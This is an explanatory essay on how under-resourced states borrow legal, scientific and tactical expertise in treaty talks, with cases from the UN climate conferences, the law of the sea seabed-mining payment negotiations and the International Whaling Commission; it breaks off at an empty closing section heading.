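# How under-resourced delegations borrow technical expertise in treaty negotiations

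## What a treaty delegation needs and where it can borrow it

A treaty delegation is the group of people a state names to speak and negotiate for it at an international conference. Rich states staff their delegations with career diplomats, government lawyers and scientists. Many small and poor states cannot, and since the 1970s they have made up part of the difference by borrowing legal, scientific or tactical expertise from outside their governments' normal staff. Their sources include law professors, campaign groups and shipping companies. Some of these outsiders send memos from outside the talks, while others join the delegation and speak for the state.

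The expertise a delegation needs to borrow depends on the work a conference requires. This is easiest to see in the UN climate talks, because the secretariat of the climate convention (the UNFCCC) publishes the names of registered participants.

### One day at a conference

The climate convention's members meet for two weeks every year in a conference of the parties, or COP. On 12 November 2025, the third day of COP30 in Belém, Brazil, a co-chair asked delegates for their views on the Adaptation Fund's annual report, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 12 November 2025* (2025). Developing countries replied that the fund had too little money, and Switzerland called for a wider range of funding sources. In a different discussion, the African Group asked how a finance committee handles members from states outside the Paris Agreement, and the co-chairs requested written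 submissions to help them prepare a draft.

Rooms like these are contact groups, which are working groups that any member state may join. Their drafts put square brackets around wording that some delegation has not yet accepted, and delegates spend much of the rest of the conference removing the brackets. They do much of this in small closed meetings that they call "informal informals". *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations* (Klöck, Baatz and Wendler, 2025) points out that chairs schedule these meetings haphazardly and at the same time as other sessions.

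Near the end of a negotiation, drafts arrive at night. At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, one version of the COP31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) is time-stamped 2:00 on 22 November, two days after the conference should have closed. Its opening lines refer to a second decision that had no number yet and whose title a footnote gives as "X". Anyone reading the draft then had to know what was being negotiated in another room. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* that the final text on loss and damage (climate harm that states cannot adapt to) also came out only on 22 November.

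The parties must then adopt the text. The climate talks run on consensus because the parties have never agreed on a voting rule. The presiding officer declares a text adopted if no state objects, so even the smallest state has a veto on paper, but in practice a state with nobody in the room has consented. Consensus works item by item. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the Antalya meeting adopted its loss and damage decisions but failed to agree on a proposed "pact". Other bodies vote. In the International Whaling Commission, a three-quarters majority can change the catch limits, which gives an outsider with a cause a reason to care about every seat, however small the country.

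### Three people, ten rooms

Formally, the climate talks hold no more than two meetings at once, excluding informal consultations. In practice, one observer at COP20 in 2014 counted at least 17 under way at the same time, without including closed meetings. When ten meetings overlap, a delegation of three can cover at most three, and fewer when its members are sleeping, eating or attending the morning meeting where their coalition settles its position for the day. According to UNFCCC's *Budget performance for the biennium 2024–2025 as at 31 December 2025* (2026), the secretariat serviced more than 5,500 meetings of all kinds at COP29 and COP30 together and processed about 1.4 million words of documents before the two sessions opened, or some 700,000 words per conference. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take one person about 47 hours, not counting the drafts written during the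 session.

Estimates of how many people a delegation needs vary. Klöck and colleagues put the threshold at about 15, though they acknowledge that this is somewhat arbitrary. In an older survey of negotiators from the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), a coalition of 39 small island and low-lying coastal states, the most common answer was four or five. Other observers saw delegations of around 17 struggle to keep up.

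Official counts show how much delegations differ in size. More than 92,000 people registered to attend COP31 in person, more than 34,000 of them in national delegations, according to Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026). Turkey, the host, registered 2,950 delegates, Brazil 1,994 and Nigeria 1,506. North Korea registered two, Eritrea and Nicaragua three each, and San Marino and Trinidad and Tobago four each. The average across roughly 190 delegations was about 180, but a few very large delegations pull that figure up. At COP28 in 2023, 32 delegations accounted for more than half of all listed participants, according to ecbi, a body that trains climate negotiators. *Which Countries Send More Delegates to Climate Change Conferences?* (Kaya and Steuer Schofield, 2020) found that the average delegation size was above the median in every year from 1995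 to 2015.

*Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations* (Klöck and Castro, 2022) uses the participant lists of 54 climate meetings from 1995 to 2019 to calculate the average number of government delegates sent by each country of 11 million people or fewer. Among the 48 least developed countries (LDCs) and small island developing states (SIDS) in this group, the median country sent an average of eight delegates to a COP and two to the technical sessions between COPs, where much of the detailed drafting gets done.

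A delegation's headcount can overstate or understate its capacity to negotiate. allAfrica's *Nigeria Ranks Third Among Countries With Highest Registered Participants* (2026) reports that 573 of Nigeria's 1,506 people held "party" badges and 933 held "party overflow" badges, but neither number shows how many of them negotiate. Guinea listed 398 delegates at the Paris COP in 2015 and two at the next technical session. Small delegations have also become less common at the COPs. Only 16 countries sent 15 people or fewer to COP28, compared with around 70 at several COPs in the late 2010s. The shortage today is therefore less of people at the annual COP than of people who can follow a technical file from one meeting to the next.

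Limited funding partly explains why some delegations are small. A UN trust fund pays for two delegates from each eligible developing country, and for a third from least developed countries and small island developing states. For COP30 the fund covered 144 countries, and Newswav's *COP30*, a Reuters story, put the total at 374 travellers, which implies that 86 states had a third delegate funded. The UN raised the daily allowance from $144 to $197 because hotel prices in Belém had risen sharply, but Climate Home News (2025) reported that the fund did not have enough money to pay the higher rate to the usual number of people. The fund had a similar shortfall in 2005, when the secretariat could not promise a second delegate even to the least developed and small island states (UNFCCC, 2005).

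The fund depends on voluntary contributions from parties to the same talks. Denmark gave $1.4 million of the $2.1 million received by late August 2025, and Azerbaijan, the host of COP29, gave $400,000, according to UNFCCC (2025). UNFCCC (2026) lists Australia, Austria and Germany as the donors for the first half of 2026. Regional bodies sometimes pay for extra delegates, as SPREP (2025), the Pacific islands' environment organisation, did for COP30 with one per island state. Klöck and colleagues calculate that the trust fund would have to quadruple its support to pay for 12 delegates from each of the LDCs and SIDS, which they think is very unlikely.

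### The skills in short supply

Paying for a fourth or fifth delegate to travel does not give a delegation a specialist. A report by ODI, a London development think tank, lists small delegations, too little negotiating experience, too narrow a range of skills and too little information among the problems of developing-country negotiators. Delegations most often lack four skills, and the two climate conferences above include an example of each.

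A treaty delegation needs legal, scientific and procedural expertise. A lawyer would notice that the Antalya draft "urges" states with overdue climate plans to submit them but uses the weaker "encourages" for states with overdue progress reports. The same draft credits the Paris Agreement with cutting expected warming from more than 4°C "according to some projections" to around 2.6°C if states carry out their plans in full, and a delegation needs a modeller to ask which projections were used and what happens if states fall short. Procedural knowledge matters because when co-chairs say they will draft from written submissions, a delegation that sends none has to argue for its wording after others have already shaped the text.

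Finally, a delegation needs to know what other states want and what they would settle for. On 20 November 2025, Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) recorded that most parties backed an African Group proposal for dividing the money left over from an old carbon-credit scheme, but that one bloc, the Like-Minded Developing Countries, opposed it. A delegate who already knew what that bloc would want in return for its agreement could have been useful that day.

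### Why a state can borrow a negotiator

Credentials are the document in which a head of state, head of government or foreign minister names the members of a delegation. The conference checks that the right person signed it but does not ask about the members' nationality or who pays their salaries. A government may therefore include a foreign law professor, a campaigner or a company engineer in its delegation, and that person then has the same access as the ambassador.

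Organisations that attend in their own name must meet a different test. UNFCCC's *Admission of observers* (2025) quotes the climate convention's rule, which admits a body that is "qualified in matters covered by the Convention" unless at least a third of the parties object. Observers can watch open sessions, lobby in corridors and hold events, but they cannot join closed sessions and propose new wording there. This makes a state's badge useful, and demand for one goes well beyond poor countries. Carbon Brief notes that Brazil gives some of its party badges to NGOs. Climate Home News' *COP observers invited to reveal who is bank-rolling their participation* (2025) reports that 68% of the lobbyists Transparency International counted at COP29 came in on national delegation badges.

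Klöck and Castro found that some delegations, especially at the technical sessions, consisted of a single outsider. They also cite political scientist François Gemenne's term "mercenary negotiators" for specialists who may assist different countries at different meetings. LDCs and SIDS relied most heavily on outsiders, while developed countries' delegations averaged 10% outsiders at most. Among the LDCs and SIDS, the share of outsiders rose with the size of the government team up to about ten people and then fell. Many of the smallest teams had no outside expert, possibly because they lacked the staff to find one, brief her and decide whether to take her advice. The delegation lists also don't always show which countries an expert helps, because advisers who serve a whole coalition often get their badges through the state that chairs it.

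### Who lends, who pays, and for what

| Supplier | Who usually pays | What the supplier gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pro bono counsel (lawyers who charge the state nothing) | The lawyers themselves, their firm or university, or a foundation behind their institute | A hand in making the law, experience, professional standing |
| NGO advisers | The NGO's donors: foundations, members, aid ministries | Entry to closed rooms and a government to table its ideas |
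| Coalition secretariats (staff who serve a group of states jointly) | Member states, often with aid donors | A lasting mandate and the posts that go with it |
| Paid consultants | The state, or an aid agency on its behalf | A fee and perhaps the next contract |
| Companies | The company | Treaty text that suits its business |

The rows overlap a good deal. For example, the volunteer lawyers who helped the small islands in the early 1990s also did much of a secretariat's work. Not all support involves an outsider representing the state. CDKN (2013), a climate and development network, describes donor agencies and private funders paying for anything from travel to help with negotiating strategy. *Emerging LDC climate negotiators shape international positions* reports on 13 early-career officials whom IIED, a London research institute, supported through the 2024 sessions; a couple of them drafted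 ministerial statements for their countries. ecbi's *2025 Annual Report* describes an off-the-record seminar near the Bonn talks in June 2025, where ecbi brought together more than 40 delegates from developing countries and Europe. Such a seminar is a fairly cheap way to learn what the other side wants. Training like this keeps the skills among the state's own officials, but it is slow, and trainees may change jobs.

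Coalitions let states borrow from each other. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) represents about a fifth of the UN's members and meets before each COP to agree on what it will ask for (Baues and Wiese 2025, *Alliance of Small Island States*). Members have to compromise, so the joint position may be some way from what a given island wants, and agreeing on it takes staff time that the weakest members do not have.

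### Capture, and who does the steering

Capture here means that a state's position comes to serve its adviser or funder rather than its own government and people. Taking advice or agreeing with an NGO is not capture. If a minister reads a proposal, understands it and wants it, it is national policy even if an outsider drafted it. The concern arises when nobody at home could have judged the proposal, or when nobody at home saw it.

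An adviser influences a delegation directly when she chooses which of ten meetings to attend, which studies to put in the briefing and which bracketed text to concede late at night. A delegation without its own lawyer has little means of checking those choices. A funder's influence comes earlier and is less direct. It decides which subjects get money and which officials get training, and may never see a draft. Even a scrupulous lawyer on a foundation's grant, who follows her client's instructions exactly, may still work only on subjects the foundation likes. The participation fund gives donors less influence. They negotiate with the people whose hotel rooms they pay for, but their money is pooled, an income-based rule decides who is eligible, and each government picks its own travellers. A donor who pays one adviser for one delegation has much more direct influence.

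### Three ways to read the practice, and why the evidence is thin

There are three views of how borrowed expertise affects negotiations, and each could be true of different treaties. Optimists hold that advisers help a state get what it already wants, putting it on a more equal footing. If they are right, a state's own priorities should reach the final text more often when it has help. Critics answer that borrowing gives advisers control over a state's positions. They would expect several states with the same NGO behind them to table the same proposals, including ones that nobody had raised in their capitals. Others doubt that expertise matters much compared with economic power, in which case the big economies would get roughly the same text whoever advised a small state such as Tuvalu.

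Some evidence suggests that skill matters. Klöck and Castro cite research that attributes part of Saudi Arabia's outsized influence in the climate talks to an able lead negotiator who came back year after year. But Saudi Arabia also had oil and money, so the case does not separate the effect of skill from that of power.

In nearly every example, it is hard to tell how much the adviser changed the treaty text, because nobody can hold the conference again without the adviser. States that seek help also differ from those that do not. A country that chairs a coalition, for example, tends to bring more outside experts, but it probably has more influence anyway because of its position. Statistical studies try to correct for such differences across many states and issues, but participant lists don't record advice sent by email.

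Testimony is not much better. An NGO that wants to impress donors may claim credit for a clause that several delegations had already proposed. Governments tend to present ideas as their own, and companies mostly prefer not to discuss their role. The firmest evidence is a paper trail in which a phrase appears in an adviser's memo, then in the state's submission, then in bracketed draft text, and finally in the treaty. Such a trail can establish where the words came from, but another delegation might still have proposed much the same thing soon afterwards.

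## A shared computer model in the law of the sea talks, 1973–1982

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea met from 1973 to 1982 to write a single treaty covering almost every use of the oceans, including mining on the deep seabed. The ocean floor beyond any country's waters holds nodules, lumps a few centimetres across that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 1970 the UN General Assembly had declared this seabed and its minerals the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority (2022), which the treaty created to run seabed mining, describes the seabed rules as the most difficult part of the treaty to negotiate.

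By the late 1970s delegates were working towards a compromise. Companies would mine some sites under contract with the Authority, and an international company called the Enterprise would mine others. Delegates still had to agree on what the companies would pay.

### Numbers that only the companies had

A resource owner can charge a miner a fixed fee, a royalty or a share of profits. The miner owes a fixed fee whatever happens. A royalty is a percentage of the value of the metal, so the miner owes it even in a year when the mine loses money. A profit share costs the miner nothing in such a year, but the owner has to trust the miner's accounts.

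Developing countries, which negotiated together as the Group of 77, wanted payments large enough to give the common heritage practical meaning. They had heard claims that the seabed held hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of minerals. Industrial countries answered that deep-sea mining was risky and that heavy payments would prevent it from starting.

Hardly any delegation could check either claim. Nobody had mined nodules commercially, so there were no accounts to inspect. The available cost data came mostly from four industry consortia with an interest in low payments, much as the companies that use AI computing power now hold the best figures on it. The US Congress's audit office reported that the industry had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on seabed mining technology (GAO, 1982). An official from a small finance ministry might not be able to tell whether a proposed 10% royalty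 was trivial or ruinous.

### The MIT cost model

J. D. Nyhart, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led a group that built a computer model of an entire deep-sea mining venture. The group wrote its main report, *A cost model of deep ocean mining and associated regulatory issues* (Nyhart, 1978), for NOAA, the US government's ocean agency. Doelling (1978), in *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining*, explained the model to companies and suggested that it could also show negotiators what their proposals would cost.

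The user starts by describing the mine. The baseline case is a site 18,000 feet deep and 1,750 nautical miles from port, yielding three million short tons of nodules a year. The program then calculates what equipment the mine needs and how much it costs. If the user enters a greater depth, for example, it recalculates the pumping power, the pipe and the ship, along with their costs. The baseline mine costs about $560 million before the first sale: $50 million for research, $16 million for exploration and $493 million for equipment and buildings. It costs another $100 million a year to run. More than two thirds of the capital spending goes on the processing plant on land, which was the more familiar part of the business.

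Revenue depends on ore grade, the share of metal recovered, and prices. The baseline nodules are 1.5% nickel, so three million tons contain 90 million pounds. The plant recovers 85.5 million pounds a year, which sells for $171 million at $2 a pound. Copper and cobalt raise annual revenue to about $258 million.

The program then subtracts each year's costs, interest and tax to get the yearly cash flow, and calculates the internal rate of return from the whole series. This is the discount rate at which the income, with later money counted for less, is worth as much as the outlay. A company will not normally invest if the return is below what it could earn elsewhere at similar risk. The baseline return was 18.14%.

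Nyhart's group ran more than 100 variations of the model. The price of nickel affected the return more than most factors a mining company could control. Cutting revenue by a quarter lowered the return by about nine percentage points, while raising running costs by a quarter lowered it by about three. A two-year delay after the money had been spent reduced the return to 12.95%.

A simplified calculation shows how payment terms affect a company's return. If a company spends the $560 million evenly over five years and then earns $158 million a year ($258 million less $100 million) for 25 years, its return is 19.1%, ignoring tax and loans. This is close to the full model's figure partly by luck, because tax lowers the return and borrowing raises it.

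| Payment to the Authority | Total paid over the mine's life | Company's return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 19.1% |
| $60 million fee in the first year | $60 million | 17.2% |
| 5% royalty on metal sales | about $323 million | 17.9% |
| 20% of yearly surplus, from the fifth year of production | about $664 million | 17.5% |

The $60 million fee reduces the company's return the most, even though it raises the least money, because the company pays it years before it earns anything. The profit share raises eleven times as much and still leaves the company with a higher return. A government that can wait does better by asking for money later. Delegates who had argued about the size of payments could see from calculations like this that timing also mattered.

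### How the model reached Koh's group

In 1978 the conference divided its most difficult issues among seven negotiating groups. It gave the financial terms to a group under Tommy Koh, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, who later became president of the conference. Outside the formal sessions, a small group of Quaker and Methodist campaigners, later known as the Neptune Group, organised seminars where Nyhart's team explained the model to delegates and answered their questions. Koh's group later used the model to compare proposals.

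Members of the US delegation used this kind of analysis too. In August 1979, James Sebenius, who worked for the delegation, and Lance Antrim, a co-author of the MIT report, wrote an informal conference paper on a Norwegian proposal for the payment terms. That month the delegation also analyzed a "mixed system" that combined royalties with profit shares.

Some developing countries had wanted large fixed payments early on, partly because they did not trust company accounts. They learned from the model that such payments could deter the investment needed to produce the revenue. Industrial countries had argued that the industry could bear very little, but the model showed that a mine earning close to the baseline return could give up a substantial share of its profits and still be worth building. Developing countries moved away from heavy early fees, and industrial countries accepted profit shares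 that rose with the mine's success.

Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, studied four negotiations in which analysts had used models and argued that a model can do some of a human mediator's work if negotiators see it as independent and credible. They can use it to learn, to find agreements that benefit both sides, and to test proposals on neutral ground. They can also abandon a position without "conceding" to an opponent. If a calculation shows that a demand would bring in less money, an ambassador can give her minister that reason for dropping it, rather than look weak at home for yielding to a rival's argument.

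The payment terms appeared in Annex III of the 1982 convention. A company could choose to pay only a royalty of 5% of the metal's value for the first ten years of production and 12% after that. Or it could pay a share of the profits attributed to mining plus a smaller royalty, which was 2% until the company had recovered its development costs with interest and 4% afterward. The profit share began at 35% and rose in steps with the return on investment, reaching 70% for the most profitable mines after they had recovered those costs. If the 4% royalty would push a company's return below 15% in any year, the rate for that year was 2%.

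These scales suited negotiators who disagreed about how profitable seabed mining would be. A delegation that expected large profits could accept a low royalty in exchange for 70% of the highest profits. A company that expected modest returns could agree to the same clause because it didn't think it would ever pay that rate. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) note that Sebenius's later book explained the financial terms partly by differences in people's probability estimates and aversion to risk.

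It is less certain how much the model contributed. The treaty text includes thresholds tied to rates of return, so cash-flow analysis likely shaped it. But land-based mining contracts use similar thresholds, so negotiators might have arrived at something like them without the model. Another reason for doubt is that the best-known accounts come from people who took part.

### Why delegates trusted an American model

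There were obvious reasons to distrust the model. A US agency had commissioned it, and Doelling's summary recommended seabed mining as a way to reduce American dependence on imported metals. The group had also sent drafts to the mining consortia for comment.

The model's openness helped to offset this. The MIT group published starting values for almost 200 variables, and users could change nearly all of them. A delegate who thought the nickel price was too low could ask for another run with a higher one, so the argument could be about particular numbers rather than the model's fairness. Nyhart's group had also developed more than three quarters of its cost estimates independently of the consortia. The results probably helped most, since a model designed to support the American position would be unlikely to show that companies could afford large profit shares.

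The forecasts were still unreliable. *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (1982) examined a mine of the same size and put the gross investment at almost $1.5 billion in 1980 dollars, with a return of only about 7%. Inflation explains some of the gap in costs, but on those figures few companies would have invested even if the Authority had charged nothing. The baseline also gave a single answer for each set of inputs, with no estimate of how likely those inputs were, so a delegation could understand every assumption and still agree to terms based on the wrong price of nickel.

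Sebenius himself warned that the kind of rationality a model offers may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values clash, as happened at the end of the conference. The Reagan administration reviewed the draft treaty in 1981 and objected, among other things, to rules that would have forced American companies to sell their technology. A payment formula could not settle whether companies should have to help a competitor owned by all states, and the United States voted against the convention in 1982.

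Industrial countries did not accept the seabed rules until a 1994 agreement rewrote them. The agreement cancelled the detailed payment scales that Koh's group had negotiated, before any company had made a payment under them. It kept only the principles that payments should be fair to both sides, comparable with those for mining on land, and simple to administer.

### A second MIT model

The Authority, which is based in Kingston, Jamaica, now has to fill the gap, and it turned to MIT again. *Development of an Economic Model and System of Payments* (Kirchain, Roth and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that MIT's Materials Systems Laboratory built under contract for the Authority. Like the 1978 model, it calculates yearly cash flow and assumes that the mine collects about three million tons a year. Its cost estimates are very different, at more than $1.6 billion for the equipment that collects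 the nodules and more than $2 billion for the processing plant. The researchers also addressed a weakness of the 1978 model by simulating thousands of possible futures, instead of just one, for the most promising payment systems.

They first kept only the systems that would leave the mining company with a return of 17%, 17.5% or 18%, and then looked for those that earned the Authority most. They reasoned that land-based mines need about 15% and that investors would want more for an untried technology. The best system was worth $660 million to the Authority in present value at a 17% return, but only about $285 million at 18%. So by choosing these targets they assumed an answer to much of what delegates were arguing about, though they gave the results for all three.

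Taking payments later still benefits the Authority, as it did in the 1970s. A 2% royalty, with 15% of profits added after five years, was worth nearly 30% more to the Authority than a flat 4% royalty and left the company with almost the same expected return.

The African Group, which negotiates for African states, used its own model in 2018 to calculate that a company paying a royalty of 2%, then 4%, would earn a 27% return, and that even a 20% royalty would leave a high return. A Chinese university's model gave 17% for a flat 2% royalty, and MIT's gave about 18%. The Authority's Council, its 36-member decision-making body, commissioned a comparison. *Financial Regimes for Polymetallic Nodule Mining* (Kirchain, Field and Roth, 2019) rebuilt the African and Chinese models from assumptions collected by questionnaire, because the researchers had no access to the models.

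All the models worked in much the same way, and the disagreement came from the inputs. The African Group assumed that a mine would run at full capacity from its first year and used 2017 metal prices. When the MIT researchers added a slower start and cut the value of the nodules by 11%, the African Group's 27% fell to 18.7%. The comparison narrowed the dispute to a few numbers but did not show whose were right, and some, such as the price of cobalt in 2045, could not be known. Kirchain and colleagues used their own values as the reference for convenience and did not claim they were definitive.

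Mining companies contest the African Group's position. *Revised contractor response to AG submissions on payment regime* (2023) answers four of the group's papers and records a two-day meeting in New York that the group had called that January. Four of its members met four mining contractors, officials from Canada, the United Kingdom and Nauru (which sponsors one of the contractors), and representatives of MIT. These developing states were using their own analysis to question companies directly, which few delegations could have done in 1975.

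Environmental groups object that the new model excludes the cost of damage to the seabed, so a payment system can look efficient even though the largest loss is not counted. Bombaka and Tippet, in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, a study commissioned by Greenpeace, used the MIT figures to estimate what governments would receive. With six mines, the average African country would get about $344,000 a year in 2028–2030 and $3.4 million a year from 2036. Companies would keep 94–98% of revenue, but that is before they pay to build and run the mines, so it is a poor guide to their profits.

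### The payment talks in 2026

The Council still has not adopted rules for commercial mining, and no payment rate is in force. In March 2026 it agreed in principle on an "equalization" measure, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations on the Mining Code*. The measure would charge more to companies whose home governments tax them lightly, so that they gain no advantage over others. By July the issue was no longer listed as outstanding, but Brazil said it might need more work, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

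On 16 July delegates discussed how the Authority could revise the system later. They disagreed over whether a new system should bind companies already mining or apply to them only with their consent, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 16 July 2026* (2026). If every forecast is unreliable, the power to change the rates may matter more than the rates themselves, which is also why companies want limits on that power. Delegates also discussed whether a review of the system should cover ways of pricing environmental damage.

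By the end of the July session, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or precautionary pause on deep sea mining. The United States, which never joined the convention, is considering applications under its own law. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026) reports that in March NOAA found an application from The Metals Company's US arm in "substantial compliance" with the requirements. If companies can mine with an American licence, the Authority may have less room to insist on high payments.

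Developing states also have trouble getting their experts to Kingston. The voluntary fund that pays for members from developing countries to attend the Authority's technical commission and finance committee is repeatedly overdrawn. In July, the Finance Committee's chair invited civil society organisations to consider contributing to it.

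## Outsiders in small states' seats at the whaling commission, 1978–2026

Koh's group borrowed a computer model but was still represented by its own delegates. At the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whale hunting under a 1946 convention, some small states went further and gave their seats to outsiders. Any state may join the commission, even if it has never hunted whales.

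### Three yes votes for every no

The commission keeps its binding rules, such as catch limits and closed areas, in a document called the Schedule. Changing it requires a three-quarters majority, not counting abstentions, so supporters need three yes votes for every no. In 1984, a proposal to limit Norway's minke whale catch to 300 failed with 15 votes in favour and 7 against, because it needed 21 in favour. The marine biologist Sidney Holt describes this vote in a memoir, *Dealing in Whales* (Ocean Sentry). Resolutions need only a simple majority but are not binding.

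Whaling countries can block a change with slightly more than a quarter of the votes. *Almost Saving Whales* (2012), an essay by the political scientist Ian Hurd, explains that even when a change passes, a government can exempt itself from the new rule by lodging an objection.

Each member government owes annual dues, loses its vote if it falls too far behind, and has to send somebody to the meeting. An outsider who pays the dues and air fare, or who serves as the delegate, can add a vote that would not otherwise be cast.

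### The Seychelles proposal of 1979

Seychelles became independent in 1976. The law of the sea talks were about to give it control over a huge area of ocean, and in 1978 its government decided to join every relevant treaty on the sea, including the whaling convention. *Negotiating the Indian Ocean Whale Sanctuary* (Holt, 2012) is the fullest account of what followed, written by a participant.

The Seychelles government favoured a worldwide halt to commercial whaling but did not expect to get the three quarters of votes needed. It instead proposed a sanctuary, which closes an area to commercial whaling whatever the state of each whale stock. A February 1979 workshop in Mexico, convened by the conservation union IUCN with support from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Wildlife Fund (WWF), had suggested protecting the eastern Indian Ocean. Seychelles asked for the whole ocean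 to be protected, from its northern coastline to the Antarctic ice.

The larger area had a scientific rationale. Whales cross management boundaries, and marking experiments had shown that minke whales from a single breeding ground could feed as much as 54 degrees of longitude apart. Closing a whole ocean to whaling would probably protect at least one entire southern population of each large species.

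Lyall Watson, a South African-born naturalist and popular author, presented the proposal as the country's alternate commissioner, or deputy head of delegation. Malcolm Forster was the delegation's legal adviser and Cornelia Durrant its political adviser. Holt was in his final year of service with the UN, and his superiors at UNEP and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) let him advise the delegation unofficially on science. He also attended the meeting as the FAO's observer and supplied its paper of technical information on the proposal. Because he was helping the delegation at the same time, other delegates had some reason to question the paper's neutrality.

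Before the meeting, Seychelles quietly consulted every Indian Ocean coastal state. Most liked the idea and none opposed it, but few belonged to the commission. Seychelles considered waiting a year for more of them to join, then decided that surprise mattered more.

The commission's scientists reached no firm conclusions. Japan argued that managing each stock separately was better and that a pause in whaling would reduce monitoring, and the Soviet Union made a similar argument. Once it was clear that the proposal lacked the votes, Seychelles moved the southern boundary from the ice edge up to 55°S, which left the main Soviet and Japanese minke whaling grounds outside the sanctuary. A preparatory committee of the full membership then backed the proposal by 14 votes to 4, with five abstentions. The final session required a three-quarters majority, so a fifth vote against would have defeated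 it. Seychelles and Australia then proposed limiting the sanctuary to ten years, with a review after five, and the commission adopted it by 16 votes to 3, with three abstentions.

The concession on the boundary lasted 15 years, until the commission declared the Southern Ocean a sanctuary too in 1994, which in effect extended protection as far as the ice.

### Whose policy it was

Holt maintains that the policy was Seychelles' own. Before joining the commission, the country had protected 42% of its land, created marine parks and passed laws to protect birds, turtles and giant tortoises. President France-Albert René supported the whale proposal vigorously. But Holt also writes that a small developing country "could not have pursued this objective successfully without substantial outside help". The money came mainly from WWF and the Threshold Foundation, founded by Prince Shahram Pahlavi-nia,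 a resident of Seychelles. When Threshold ran out of money a few years later, the head of the International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW) helped to find a replacement.

Holt was an interested party. He later served as alternate commissioner for Seychelles, and he published his account as a representative of IFAW. But some of his evidence does not depend on his impartiality. A government that joins every ocean treaty is not acting only on the wishes of whale campaigners, and advisers cannot hold high-level consultations with governments across an ocean unless their own government wants them to. Seychelles also declared its waters a protected zone for marine mammals, which limited its own ability to license whalers there.

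WWF had also helped train the country's rangers and wildlife managers, so outsiders influenced conservation thinking in Seychelles as well as its delegation. Still, some people in Seychelles could judge the proposal, and the president wanted it, so this looks more like help than capture. Without Watson and Holt, Seychelles might well have joined the commission and said little.

Egypt, India, Kenya, Mauritius and Oman joined the network over the next few years, although Mauritius neither attended meetings nor paid its dues. A man who had helped Holt with research at the Seychelles High Commission in London served for a while on Oman's delegation. In 1982 Seychelles proposed setting all commercial catch limits to zero, and the proposal became the moratorium that is still in force.

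### Who paid for the seats before 1982

The moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions. It would still have passed with four supporters absent, but not with five. Campaigners and their critics agree that the new members very probably decided the vote. Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission* credits the moratorium to an influx, from 1979, of countries that had never hunted whales but cared about their future.

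Six Caribbean governments give another explanation of that influx. Their commissioners said in a 2003 joint statement, reproduced in Scoop's *Caribbean Nations Applaud Whaling Commission*, that some campaign groups had "originally paid for the membership of Caribbean nations" and used their own people as the islands' commissioners. They said the islands later removed these "false commissioners" after finding that they were not acting in the national interest.

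Other evidence supports part of this. Holt himself writes that NGOs encouraged and supported the developing countries that joined, and Hurd says anti-whaling groups backed many of the new members. The American whale biologist Roger Payne served as scientific adviser to Antigua and Barbuda. The Seychelles delegation had foreign money and advisers, so such an arrangement was possible.

The claim about dues and commissioners in the Caribbean is weaker. The 2003 statement names no commissioners and gives no sums or dates, and the groups it lists are the sponsors of a campaign newsletter that had just insulted the signatories. St Kitts and Nevis, one of the six, became independent only in 1983, so it cannot have had a vote in 1982. Only a government could appoint a commissioner, so if the story is true, island ministers either agreed to the arrangement or signed without asking much about it.

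### Japan recruits in its turn

Some members worried as early as 1979 that countries lending their flags to unregulated "pirate" whalers would join the commission and shift the balance back toward whaling. The pro-whaling side gained new members after the moratorium, and Japanese officials spoke fairly openly about how this happened.

In June 1999 the Associated Press, quoted in Animal People's *Whalers' covert strategy confirmed* (1999), reported that Japan hoped to use financial assistance to coax developing countries into the commission. It cited Hideki Moronuki, an official at the ministry responsible for fisheries. Two years later Masayuki Komatsu, a senior official of Japan's Fisheries Agency, told Australian television that Japan lacked military power and so relied on diplomacy and development aid to win support. He added, "I think there is nothing wrong." A 2001 opinion column in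 The Japan Times called this bribery and listed eight countries, six of them in the Caribbean, whose votes it said Japan had bought. It quoted Atherton Martin, a former environment minister of Dominica, as saying that Japanese minders followed delegates even to cocktail parties.

These statements are good evidence that Japan used aid to gain support, but they don't tie any particular grant to a particular vote. Japan gives aid to many countries for many reasons, and a fishing port is useful to an island however its commissioner votes. Opponents of whaling have made more specific accusations. A 2011 campaigners' release on Scoop, *Corruption at the International Whaling Commission stopped*, alleged that Japan paid some members' dues, transport and hotels, plus $1,000 a day in pocket money for each delegate. The release described this as something people assumed and provided no documents.

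The Caribbean commissioners replied in 2003 that they supported the "sustainable use" of whales as a principle, and that larger countries and campaign groups were the ones applying pressure, including threats to boycott their bananas and tourism. If those threats were real, a small state stood to lose money whichever way it voted. Daven Joseph, Antigua and Barbuda's commissioner, was blunter in 2024. Asked about a possible exchange of votes for money, he pointed to more than $200 million in Japanese assistance over two decades and said, "Is that wrong?", according to OceanCare's *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution* (2026), a release from a marine conservation group.

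At its June 2006 meeting in St Kitts, the commission voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. Denmark, which also speaks for Greenland and the Faroe Islands, cast the deciding vote. MercoPress's *Fears that IWC might become a "whalers' club"* (2006) describes the result as the pro-whaling side's first majority on a key issue since the ban. It also reports that both sides cajoled friendly governments over dues and votes, and quotes a St Kitts and Nevis delegate, Daven Joseph, apparently the man who later represented Antigua and Barbuda.

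The declaration had no legal force. If the same 32 governments had opposed a proposal to lift the ban, its backers would have needed 96 votes, more than the commission has members. New recruits were therefore much more useful for blocking changes than for passing them. By 2012 the membership was about evenly split, according to Hurd, and neither side could change the rules.

### Rules on dues and travel

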